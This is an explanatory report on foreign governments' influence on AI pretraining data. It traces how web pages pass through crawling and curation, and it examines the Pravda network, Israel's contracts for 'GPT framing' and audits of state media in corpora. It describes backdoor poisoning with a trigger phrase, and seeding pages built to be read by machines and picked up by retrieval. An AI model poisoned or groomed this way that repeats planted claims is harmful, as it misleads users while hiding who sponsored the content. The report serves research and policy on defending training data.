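# Foreign influence on AI pretraining data and the policies proposed to protect it

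## How does text from the open web get into a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of its development, gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it better predicts the text in a corpus, a collection of documents that can include billions of web pages. ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that received further training after this stage.

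Most of the text in the training corpora whose contents developers have disclosed comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, including governments. State broadcasters and news agencies put out large amounts of free text in many languages, and some governments appear to publish partly so that AI developers will collect it. Foreign influence on pretraining data is the effect that such publishing has, or could have, on what a model tells users in other countries. The possible size of that effect depends first on what happens to a page between publication and training.

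### From web page to corpus

Suppose a state news agency publishes an article in English about a border dispute. Commercial developers reveal little about how they would handle it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, documents its models much more fully. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a recent model, gives the number of documents at almost every step.

First, a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves their contents, has to find the article. Large AI companies run their own crawlers. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a non-profit that offers a free public archive of crawled pages. Its crawler, CCBot, can discover pages by following links from other sites. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive is a sample of the web and generally holds a random subset of any site's pages. The article may therefore be missing, either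 by chance or because nobody links to it or the agency's own site blocks the crawler. A site with thousands of well-linked pages will probably still have some of them in the archive, and a page that one crawl missed may turn up in the next. Olmo 3 drew on 104 separate crawls, the last from December 2024, so an article published in 2025 came too late for this model.

The archive stores raw page code. Extraction software pulls out the readable text and discards navigation menus and other boilerplate. This step removes some of what a human visitor sees, even from pages that are kept.

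Curation comes next, and it removes most of what the crawlers collected. The Olmo team began with crude rules. They used a blocklist of web addresses to discard spam and adult sites, then dropped documents that were very short or very long, full of symbols, internally repetitive or padded with common spam phrases. A language classifier kept only English. If the agency had published in Belarusian, the classifier would have removed its article from this corpus, but not necessarily from others. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose builders started with the documents that an English filter rejects, which make up about 60% of Common Crawl's documents.

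Removing duplicates matters a good deal for state media because news agencies produce copy for other outlets to reprint. The Olmo team did it in three passes. They first computed a short fingerprint of each document and deleted exact copies. They then compared documents for overlapping wording, so that one story on several sites with different headers counted once, and kept the most recently crawled version. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across the corpus, leaving at least one occurrence of each. A government therefore gains little by posting identical text on a hundred sites, though rewording or translating the text would get around these rules more easily. Other developers are less strict. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) note in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that FineWeb's developers remove duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stays online for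 years can enter the corpora several times.

The team then gave each surviving document a topic label and a quality score. They trained the quality classifier to distinguish examples of good text, mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, from a sample of ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means a document resembles a helpful explanation. To choose the final mix of topics, they trained many small models on different blends and picked the proportions predicted to give the best test results. That mix leans heavily towards science, mathematics and software, which leaves less room for news and politics.

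| Step in building Olmo 3's web corpus | What removes a page | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | No links, a refusal by the site, chance | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Blocklist, odd length, symbols, repetition, spam, not English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Another identical copy | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | A newer version with almost the same text | 9.8 billion |
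| Repeated passages | Little left after the cuts | 9.7 billion |
| Quality and topic mix | Low score, or a topic with a small share | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty crawled documents reached the final corpus. Most of the rejected documents were spam, duplicates or written in other languages, so the selection was less strict than that figure suggests. Roughly a third of the documents left after deduplication were included. Web pages made up 76% of the final corpus, and the rest was academic papers, code, mathematics and a small amount of Wikipedia text.

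None of these steps tests whether a claim is true, and only the blocklist depends on who published it. The filters will tend to keep text from a state news agency because its professional writers produce clean, well-organised prose of ordinary length.

Control over the route is split. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, divide it among site owners, who determine what can appear on a page, crawler operators and developers, who determine what gets captured, and developers alone, who determine what survives curation. An outsider who wants text in a corpus controls none of these decisions directly and has to play the odds. (Graf and colleagues also measured those odds for one kind of attack, a matter for a later section.)

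### What training does to the text

In pretraining, the article becomes perhaps a thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, in a corpus of 5.9 trillion. Each prediction shifts the model's parameters slightly rather than storing the article for later reference, and the effect of one article mixes with that of every other document on the subject. A claim that recurs in many documents is more likely to leave a usable pattern, especially in a data void, a subject on which there is little reliable text to compete with the claim. Occasionally a model retains a passage almost word for word. Researchers use memorisation tests to check for this, giving a model the start of a known text to see whether it completes the rest.

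After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text and practice tasks, then in another stage on long documents. The last step was post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The team first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

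By this point the article can no longer drop out, but its influence can fade. Post-training may teach a model to give balanced answers on disputed borders whatever it absorbed earlier, or it may leave the earlier pattern largely intact, particularly on subjects that nobody thought to include. Hershkovitz (2026) explains in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that post-training is itself vulnerable because its datasets are much smaller and narrower, so a few bad examples have more effect. To reach those datasets, however, an attacker would usually need influence over the people or suppliers who produce the examples, not just a website.

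### Inviting and refusing crawlers

Site owners have had a way to address crawlers since 1994, when Martijn Koster devised the robots exclusion protocol. An owner places a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of the site and lists which crawlers may visit which parts. Two lines are enough to refuse Common Crawl:

```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

*RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made the convention a formal internet standard. Under it, a crawler follows the rules addressed to it by name or, if there are none, the rules addressed to all crawlers. If it finds neither, or if the site has no such file, it may collect everything. The rules are requests and, in the standard's words, "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler that disregards them meets no technical barrier unless the owner adds one, such as a password.

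Many website owners also use robots.txt to announce a sitemap, a list of the site's pages with details such as the date of the last change. *What are Sitemaps?*, the protocol's own introduction, describes these lists as hints that supplement links and don't guarantee inclusion. CCBot uses any sitemap that a robots.txt file announces. Common Crawl's own robots.txt file lets all robots crawl everything except search queries and lists a sitemap for them.

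A newspaper that lives on subscriptions or licensing fees has good reason to keep AI companies from taking its articles for nothing. A government that funds a news service to spread its views has no such reason, because it gains from every additional reader. Li and colleagues point to this difference when they explain how state media get into training corpora: the material is free, plentiful and available in many languages, while other news publishers have been opting out. Each independent newspaper that opts out slightly raises the remaining publishers' share of the training data.

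Websites will soon be able to refuse AI training more easily. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt instruction against AI training, in place of separate rules for each company's crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will apply it from February 2027, Google plans to follow early that year, and OpenAI has promised it "in the coming months". Anthropic has begun to recognise the signal and is extending it across its services. The specification is still a draft. It also lets a site express a preference in favour of training, path by path, so a ministry could use it to invite training as readily as a newspaper could use it to refuse.

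### What a model learned and what it looks up

A chatbot can repeat the border article without having trained on it. Many assistants use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question, add the pages they find to the model's input, and have the model write an answer from them. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, distinguishes AI training, which uses a document to modify a model's learned parameters, from AI use, which supplies the document as input.

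Companies also use separate crawlers for training and search. OpenAI collects possible training text with GPTBot and builds ChatGPT's search results with OAI-SearchBot, so a site can accept one and refuse the other. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's request calls for it. Because a person started the visit, OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply. Anthropic has three similar programs. The separation is incomplete. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, and Google's version of the new opt-out will also keep a site's pages out of Gemini answers that draw on the web.

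Developers can remove propaganda from an assistant's search results more quickly than from a trained model. If an assistant retrieves propaganda, its developer can remove the site from the search index, and the next answer will not use it. When a site owner opts out of OpenAI's search, the change takes about 24 hours to take effect. When a site blocks Anthropic's training crawler, the block covers only the site's "future materials". It does not change a model that has already been trained, because an article's effect is spread across the model's parameters and there is no single entry to delete. Developers can train the model further to suppress a particular answer, but Graf and colleagues note that a real repair may require retraining from scratch. For Olmo 3, training the base model took over 90% of all the computing.

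Retrieval is also easier to observe than training. An assistant that has looked something up often shows a link, and a reader can see when the link leads to a state news agency. Patterns learned in training carry no record of where they came from. A chatbot that repeats a government's line might have learned it in training, retrieved it a second earlier, or picked it up from independent newspapers quoting the government, and readers can seldom tell which from the answer alone.

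### Three kinds of foreign influence

Governments can affect this process in quite different ways, and a policy that suits one may be useless against another.

**Bulk state publishing** is the large, steady output of state-controlled media, meaning outlets whose editorial line a government controls. They write for people at home and abroad, and their text reaches AI developers as a by-product. It is also the most visible kind, since the outlets publish under their own names at well-known addresses. Outlets can be hard to classify because state funding alone does not make them state-controlled. The BBC, for example, is a public broadcaster with editorial independence, unlike the Russian network RT. State Media Monitor, a database of such outlets, uses seven grades between full state control and full independence, and outlets move between them. In 2025, it reclassified the US agency behind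 Voice of America from independent to state-controlled.

**Seeding** means publishing text so that crawlers or AI systems will pick it up. It is popularly called "LLM grooming", and the usual example is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites. Because the text is meant for machines, a seeding operation doesn't need human readers, good writing or a reputation. It needs quantity and reach, so it helps to publish on many sites and in many languages. The pages are public, but whoever runs them may hide the sponsor, and their purpose is even harder to establish. An open robots.txt file and a tidy sitemap don't show intent, because sites that want visitors from search engines have them too. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as an official's own statements or the fact that a site publishes enormous amounts of text for almost no human readers.

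**Backdoor poisoning** is the most covert method. Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in training data to change how the resulting model behaves, so much seeding counts as an attempt at it. A backdoor is a narrower form in which the attacker plants documents that pair a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with a chosen behaviour, so that the model acts normally until the trigger appears. Hershkovitz gives the example of a security camera that classifies anything bearing a certain sticker as a safe object. A poisoned language model might answer questions about an election accurately except when they contain the trigger phrase. Causing a specific malfunction takes far less text than shifting a model's general outlook, but the attack depends on secrecy. The planted documents are a handful among billions, and routine tests will miss the behaviour unless a tester happens to use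 the trigger. In April 2026, Hershkovitz described poisoning attacks on language models already in public use as still largely theoretical.

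## Which governments have tried to place text where AI crawlers will collect it?

State text can reach a corpus through ordinary publishing, so showing that a government tried to put it there requires evidence of purpose. Sometimes a contract or a contractor states the aim. Israel, for example, has hired an American firm under a contract that names "GPT conversations" as a target. More often, analysts infer the aim from how a group of websites looks and behaves. Russia's Pravda network is far larger and better known than the Israeli effort, but the belief that it exists to influence AI still rests on inference.

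### How the Pravda network grew

The network predates concern about chatbots. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, found it in 2023 through a French-language site, pravda-fr.com. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how investigators used shared servers, page templates and icons to link that site to 192 others. Most were local news sites for Russian and Ukrainian towns, the oldest dating from 2013, and much of their content was about topics such as sport and festivals. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers there. In June 2023 they opened five more, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

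The sites carried no original reporting. Their operators used software to copy posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, articles from news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and notices from local official websites. They apparently machine-translated the agency articles for the Western sites, which once turned the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, into "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

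VIGINUM attributed the network to Tigerweb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, and the Finnish company CheckFirst also traced it to a Crimean IT company, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025, and that it listed the company for running the network. These findings identify an operator, but not who commissioned the work or what instructions came with it, which would be the most useful facts for judging intent.

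By early 2025 the Pravda network had about 150 active sites, some 40 of them in Russian, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) gives the most quoted figure for its output, 3.6 million articles in 2024. That figure is an estimate based on the work of researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation. They found more than 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, according to InfoRadar (2025), the Romanian defence ministry's site on disinformation. They warned that they were probably seeing only part of the output. The order of magnitude looks right, since the dashboard introduced in DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* draws on more than 3.7 million articles.

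Links to the sites have also spread to places that readers trust more and crawlers give higher priority. VIGINUM found an early case from December 2023, when a user cited two pravda-fr.com articles in a day-old French Wikipedia entry about a naval operation in the Red Sea. DFRLab and CheckFirst then searched Wikipedia and X systematically. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that links to the network had grown exponentially since the invasion, both in Wikipedia's source lists and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to one another's posts. Such links help crawlers like CCBot find pages, but they are weak evidence of a plan, because an editor who mistook a Pravda site for a newspaper could add the same link as an editor working for Tigerweb.

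### Are machines the intended readers?

Sophia Freuden and her colleagues at the American Sunlight Project investigated 108 of the network's new domains and subdomains. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025), they concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood large-language models" with pro-Kremlin material. They called the technique LLM grooming.

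They infer that the sites are probably aimed at software rather than human readers, because the operators keep publishing thousands of near-identical pages a day across many domains even though hardly anyone visits. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that in November 2023 the five Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, and that the French one had 10,700. It later put the English site at fewer than 1,000 unique visitors a month. The French Telegram channel posted around the clock to 119 subscribers. According to Resilience Media's summary, people who do visit the sites complain that the pages are clunky, badly translated and hard to navigate.

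These facts show that the sites fail to attract people, but not that nobody wanted them to. Several other explanations fit at least part of the pattern.

VIGINUM explained much of it by search ranking, a year before anyone coined the term "LLM grooming". The sites ranked low for common queries such as "France Ukraine" but high for rare, topical ones. In October 2023, for example, pravda-fr.com came first on Google for "leader palestine syndicate". Ranking high for thousands of rare queries takes an enormous number of pages, most of which will get few visits. The AI explanation could also be true. InfoRadar gives the network both aims, and the same pages could serve both because an assistant that searches the web may pick up whatever ranks well.

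**Getting round sanctions** explains why the network copies Russian outlets. The EU has banned several of them, and DFRLab found that the network republishes their material on domains the bans don't cover. Sanctions are a less convincing explanation for the network's expansion into country after country, because its mirror sites have too few visitors to win back much of the lost audience.

Another possibility is that whoever pays for the network rewards **volume**. A contractor paid by the article, or by the number of countries covered, would automate everything, neglect the translation and not worry about traffic. This is conjecture, since no evidence about Tigerweb's terms supports it, but it would explain the low traffic and poor quality at least as well as an aim of influencing AI models does. Some contracts in the business do set volume targets. Israel's contract with Clock Tower X,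 for example, requires at least 50 million impressions (showings of its content) a month.

The operators were running local news portals of this sort years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they can't have invented the format for chatbots. They may have started using it for that purpose later. In 2024 they expanded into more countries and languages while their audiences stayed tiny, which fits that explanation, though volume targets would produce the same expansion.

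The method is also only partly suited to pretraining, because developers remove most identical copies when they curate their data, though not the translations. This imperfect fit is weak evidence of whether Tigerweb was targeting training corpora, because its staff may not know how developers build them.

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, has come closest to a statement of intent from the Russian side. Western researchers have linked him to other pro-Russian fake news sites. The Decoder quotes him telling a Moscow conference that the more diverse information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI". He was describing how the technique works, and in the quoted remark he doesn't mention the Pravda network or claim to speak for the Russian government. But the remark shows that the idea was circulating among pro-Kremlin propagandists by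 early 2025, which makes the inference about Tigerweb easier to believe.

Later accounts often omit the American Sunlight Project's qualifier "appears". Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, an entry in a database of foreign interference, treats both the aim and its success as established. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* asserts that the network "aims (and succeeds) at polluting" language models, and DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls the network "almost certainly intended" to shape some models' answers. The DFRLab investigation also found the network's pages in Common Crawl, but this is stronger evidence of exposure than of intent, since CCBot would have collected many of them whatever the network's purpose. The evidence from traffic, design and timing makes it plausible that the network aims to influence AI models,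 perhaps alongside older aims, but doesn't justify "almost certainly". An internal Tigerweb document or a former employee's account could settle the question.

### Israel's contract for "GPT framing"

The Israeli case is much better documented, largely because of the U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The act requires anyone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file the contract and submit copies of the material.

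Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed part of Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign. Sludge's *Israel's new U.S. influence campaigns target TikTok, churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the firm registered on September 18, 2025, for work worth $6 million through the end of that year. The money came through the German arm of Havas, a French communications group. Most of the work was conventional, and at least 80% of the content had to suit young adults on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and podcasts. But under a new kind of clause, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, the firm would also supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

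Parscale confirmed the clause's meaning to a reporter for the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, saying he was using websites to influence both search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The newspaper found at least 11 sites with separate names and apparent identities, including a legal blog, a fact-checking service and a page about Iran. Each carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it for the State of Israel. Parscale rejects the label "foreign influence campaign". He says the sites correct false claims and that it is ethical to make sure AI systems carry accurate information.

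Parscale's team designed the sites for machines to read. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built nine sites and a mock AI platform, then checked whether the platform drew on them. The designers concluded that AI systems favour pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. Writing such pages is nearly the opposite of the Pravda network's approach, and those qualities would also help a page pass the quality filters that developers apply to training data.

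Even here, the stated aim is retrieval rather than training. The contract concerns what happens in "GPT conversations", and Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that the work makes systems "more likely to retrieve" the information when a user asks. Some press accounts describe the contract as an effort to train chatbots, which goes beyond its wording. Training crawlers can also collect pages written for retrieval, so the sites may still end up in training corpora.

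It is also unclear how well the sites work. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using the sites but gave no data. Neither Axios nor the *Washington Examiner* got a chatbot to cite one. A Drop Site investigation, carried in the Quincy Institute's *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (2026), reports that the effort is working. It bases this on the judgment of disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's own analysis of chatbot queries and training data.

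### The filings of 2026

Israel renewed the arrangement in 2026 and hired a second firm, Piro, based in New York. The documents have become less explicit as the sums have grown.

| Document | Value | Stated purpose | Mentions AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X contract, August 2025 | $6 million | Content for young adults, search optimisation, "GPT framing" | Yes |
| Clock Tower X filing, June 2026 | $4.5 million a month, April to October | Digital advertising, for a campaign against antisemitism | No |
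| Piro work order, April 2026 | $900,000 | A "Digital Storytelling Pilot" for digital and social media | No |
| Piro's later work order, 2026 | $100,000 | "Accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects | No |

Clock Tower X (2026) described its renewed work to the U.S. Justice Department as strategic communications, planning and media services. The seven monthly payments total $31.5 million. Drop Site puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, a figure other outlets have repeated as the price of influencing chatbots. Nobody outside the deal can tell what share goes to the websites. Axios found that Parscale's team was also running a text-messaging campaign and ordinary digital advertising, which can be expensive. The websites haven't stopped. A Justice Department register lists more than 30 submissions of Clock Tower X's published material between late May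 and early August 2026.

The claim that Piro is targeting AI relies more on inference than the same claim about Clock Tower X. In August 2026 the firm launched the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that resembles an American think tank, and published more than 100 unsigned reports within weeks. According to a notice on the site, Piro distributes the material for LaPam, Israel's government advertising agency. Piro's registration, on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), does not mention an AI aim. Politis makes the same contrast with Clock Tower X in its summary of the Politico story that first drew attention to the filing. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's job was to publish accurate information and counter misinformation about Israel.

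Reporters have still assembled a fairly strong circumstantial case. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization". Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) quotes the firm's website, which offers "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", and a LinkedIn post in which Rosenberg described spending months working out how chatbots compose their answers. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* adds that the Hanover site has an llms.txt file, a plain-text guide that makes a site easier for language models to read. Such a file has little use except to AI systems, unlike an open robots.txt file or a sitemap, although ordinary businesses publish them too. Both outlets also ran Hanover articles through AI-detection software, which classed every one as machine-written, but this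 is weaker evidence because plenty of people use AI to write for human readers.

The format of the reports fits the theory. The Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) opens with a question, lists five key findings (four with figures), answers further questions under separate headings and ends with frequently asked questions. It repeats some statistics several times, each with its source beside it, so a system that pulls out a single passage gets a complete, cited answer. The notice about the Israeli government appears only at the foot of the page. A chatbot's user may never see it, because a retrieval system that takes one passage could leave it out, as could extraction software that discards footers when a developer builds a corpus.

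Another Hanover Institute report, *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), compares how ChatGPT and Reddit's search answered the same 20 questions. It found that ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit affirmed it by about seven to one. Hanover clearly pays attention to what chatbots say, but so do many researchers who don't want to change it. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, told Responsible Statecraft that the pages seem designed to reach Americans through either search engines or chatbots. Influencing AI is probably one of Hanover's aims, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the Pravda network because the contractor advertises the technique under its own name.

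The project's cost is uncertain. Some reports link the $900,000 work order to Hanover, but $400,000 of it was for video crews, actors, locations and editing. The later order, for two monthly payments of $50,000, fits a website of written reports better. The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings show what the contracts were worth, not what Israel paid. Piro was still submitting material in September 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

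### China and Iran

DFRLab also found pages from Glassbridge in its audit of Common Crawl. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of companies that run fake news sites with pro-Beijing content. Finding these pages in the archive justifies further investigation but, as with the Pravda sites, doesn't show why they were published. Glassbridge's operators could be writing for AI systems, for search engines or for a client who wants articles published.

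China and Iran run state-controlled media, such as China's Xinhua and Iran's Press TV, that publish large amounts of text in English and many other languages. Crawlers can collect this text as easily as anyone else's. Showing that either government deliberately places it for AI crawlers would take the kind of evidence that exists for Israel, such as a contract clause, a contractor's admission or a site built and tested for machines. Such evidence is much easier to get when a government hires American firms, which have to file their contracts, than when it uses companies in Crimea, Beijing or Tehran. That is partly why Israel is prominent in this section, and its prominence is a poor guide to which government is trying hardest.

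## How much state-controlled text is in the training corpora?

State-controlled media supply a small part of the text available for training, roughly two in every thousand pages of a recent English web corpus. Text from the Pravda network appears to be much rarer. The shares vary widely between languages and subjects, and a count of available text doesn't show what any particular model learned from.

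Researchers have looked for state-controlled text at two stages of data preparation. DFRLab searched Common Crawl's raw archive, which includes pages that developers would later discard. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and FineWeb2, two public corpora built from that archive, so the pages they found had already passed one team's filtering.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab counted the pages that Common Crawl had saved from news-pravda.com, the network's English-language site. There were 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The investigators think the crawler had begun to treat the domain as more valuable. The site's robots.txt file and sitemap also made its pages easy to find. Still, the site added pages much faster than Common Crawl saved them.

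Even after a thousandfold rise, Pravda pages make up a very small share of Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports that the month's crawl held 2.29 billion pages. If it had contained all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would have made up about 0.0017% of it, or one page in 57,000. The true share was probably lower, because the 40,000 pages accumulated over several crawls, and the previous month's crawl alone held 2.61 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). A developer building an English corpus would remove the roughly 60% of documents in other languages, which would raise the maximum share to about one page in 23,000.

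That figure covers only one site. The whole Pravda network has published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages, according to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). Some of the other sites may account for a larger share of the text in their own languages, where there is less other text.

For a broader count in *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the network and found nearly two million matches for 2024 alone. This number is probably far too high, because two-thirds of the matches were in Slovak or Ukrainian, and mainstream newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine also have "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi estimated that only 2.68% of the matching documents were hardcore propaganda.

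The chipmaker Nvidia built a corpus called Nemotron and sorted it by quality. Brandizzi found 30 matching documents per million in the high-quality part and two per million in the low-quality part. If the list did match real newspapers, that would explain some of the difference. But the quality filters also score tidy prose highly, which would produce the same pattern.

DFRLab concludes that this much Russian propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The page counts don't justify that confidence, because any effect would depend on how many other pages cover the same subject and how much Pravda text remains after curation.

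### State media in a filtered corpus

The second audit is much broader. Li and colleagues started from State Media Monitor's list of outlets, used a language model to suggest each outlet's web addresses, and checked the suggestions by hand. They then extracted every page matching the resulting 1,183 addresses from FineWeb, which covers English crawls from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024. After they dropped countries and languages with very few pages, their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contained 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

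About half of those are repeats. Counting each web address only once reduces the total to 58 million, and nearly all of the reduction is in English, which falls from 79 million to 21 million. Li and colleagues use the larger number because training on the whole corpus would include the repeats.

For most of their analysis they reduce State Media Monitor's seven grades to two groups, controlled and independent. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in the first crawl of 2013 and 93% in mid-2025. Press coverage of such a number could easily suggest that propaganda has flooded the corpus. But over the same period, state media of every kind fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two series gives a clearer picture:

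| English crawl | All state media, as share of all pages | Controlled outlets | Independent outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus is only slightly higher than it was in 2013 and less than half its 2017 level. Independent public broadcasters' share has changed more, falling almost to zero.

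The two shifts in the balance between state-controlled and independent pages had different causes. In 2016, the number of state-controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In the recent shift, the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of state-controlled pages changed far less.

"Controlled" also covers a wider range of outlets than the word suggests. The United States supplies the most controlled pages in English, about 9 million, because Li and colleagues apply State Media Monitor's 2025 grades to every year, and those grades count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled. Russia is second with 8.3 million, followed by Singapore, South Africa and Qatar, and China is sixth with 2.4 million. Readers may dispute some of these labels, but the trend doesn't depend on the 2025 reclassification, since the controlled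 share also rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 grades.

These sites also publish non-political articles. The dataset's sample entries include an item about honey from Azerbaijan's state news agency and a Qatari newspaper's report on English football.

Russia's 8.3 million pages make up about one in 3,000 English pages in FineWeb. The English Pravda site accounted for at most one in 23,000. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over twelve years of filtered text, while the second covers a single year of raw text. Still, it suggests that ordinary publishing by RT, Sputnik and TASS has made far more Russian state text available to English-language models than Pravda, the best-known seeding operation, has.

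Matching by web address misses state media articles that a private website reprinted or the Pravda network copied. WorldStateMedia's shares are therefore best read as a minimum for text that state media wrote, wherever it ended up. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of research by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, describes government-linked writing as widespread in training datasets, with China a prominent case.

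### Why independent broadcasters disappeared

Li and colleagues attribute the recent shift to publishers opting out of crawling. They infer this from the page counts, without comparing each broadcaster's lost pages with its robots.txt file. Research on news sites makes their explanation convincing, at least for the first part of the shift.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets for bias and accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The study also used old copies of the files to trace how the rules had changed. The table compares its figures for Common Crawl's crawler with WorldStateMedia's figures for the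 nearest crawl.

| Date | Reputable news sites refusing CCBot | Controlled share of English state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 70% |
| Early 2024 | 32.8% | 81% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 80% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 83% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 86% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 93% |

The controlled share first jumped in early 2024, according to the crawl-by-crawl figures in the WorldStateMedia study, although the study's text dates the climb to late 2024. The jump came just after the rush to refuse CCBot, which began when OpenAI announced its own crawler in August 2023. The last rise, from 86% to 93%, came while refusals were barely increasing. A few large broadcasters may explain it. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States supplied about three-quarters of all the independent pages in English, so one organisation's decision can shift the overall share. The BBC,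 for instance, is now on Common Crawl's public list of publishers that have asked it not to crawl their sites, according to Press Gazette.

The researchers did not design their sample or ratings to single out state media, so their comparison with misinformation sites applies to state-controlled outlets only by analogy. But it does suggest that the publishers withdrawing from training data are disproportionately the reliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found the same pattern in a different sample. OpenAI's training crawler was disallowed by 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting, 8.4% of those with a mixed rating and 3.7% of those with a low one.

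Comparing robots.txt files somewhat overstates the difference, because a site can also block a crawler's requests directly. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked them.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share of tokens from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases. They don't claim that opt-outs caused the fall, and other kinds of web text may have grown faster. A developer who relied on automatic quality scores would not have noticed the fall, because the share of FineWeb that a standard classifier rates as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

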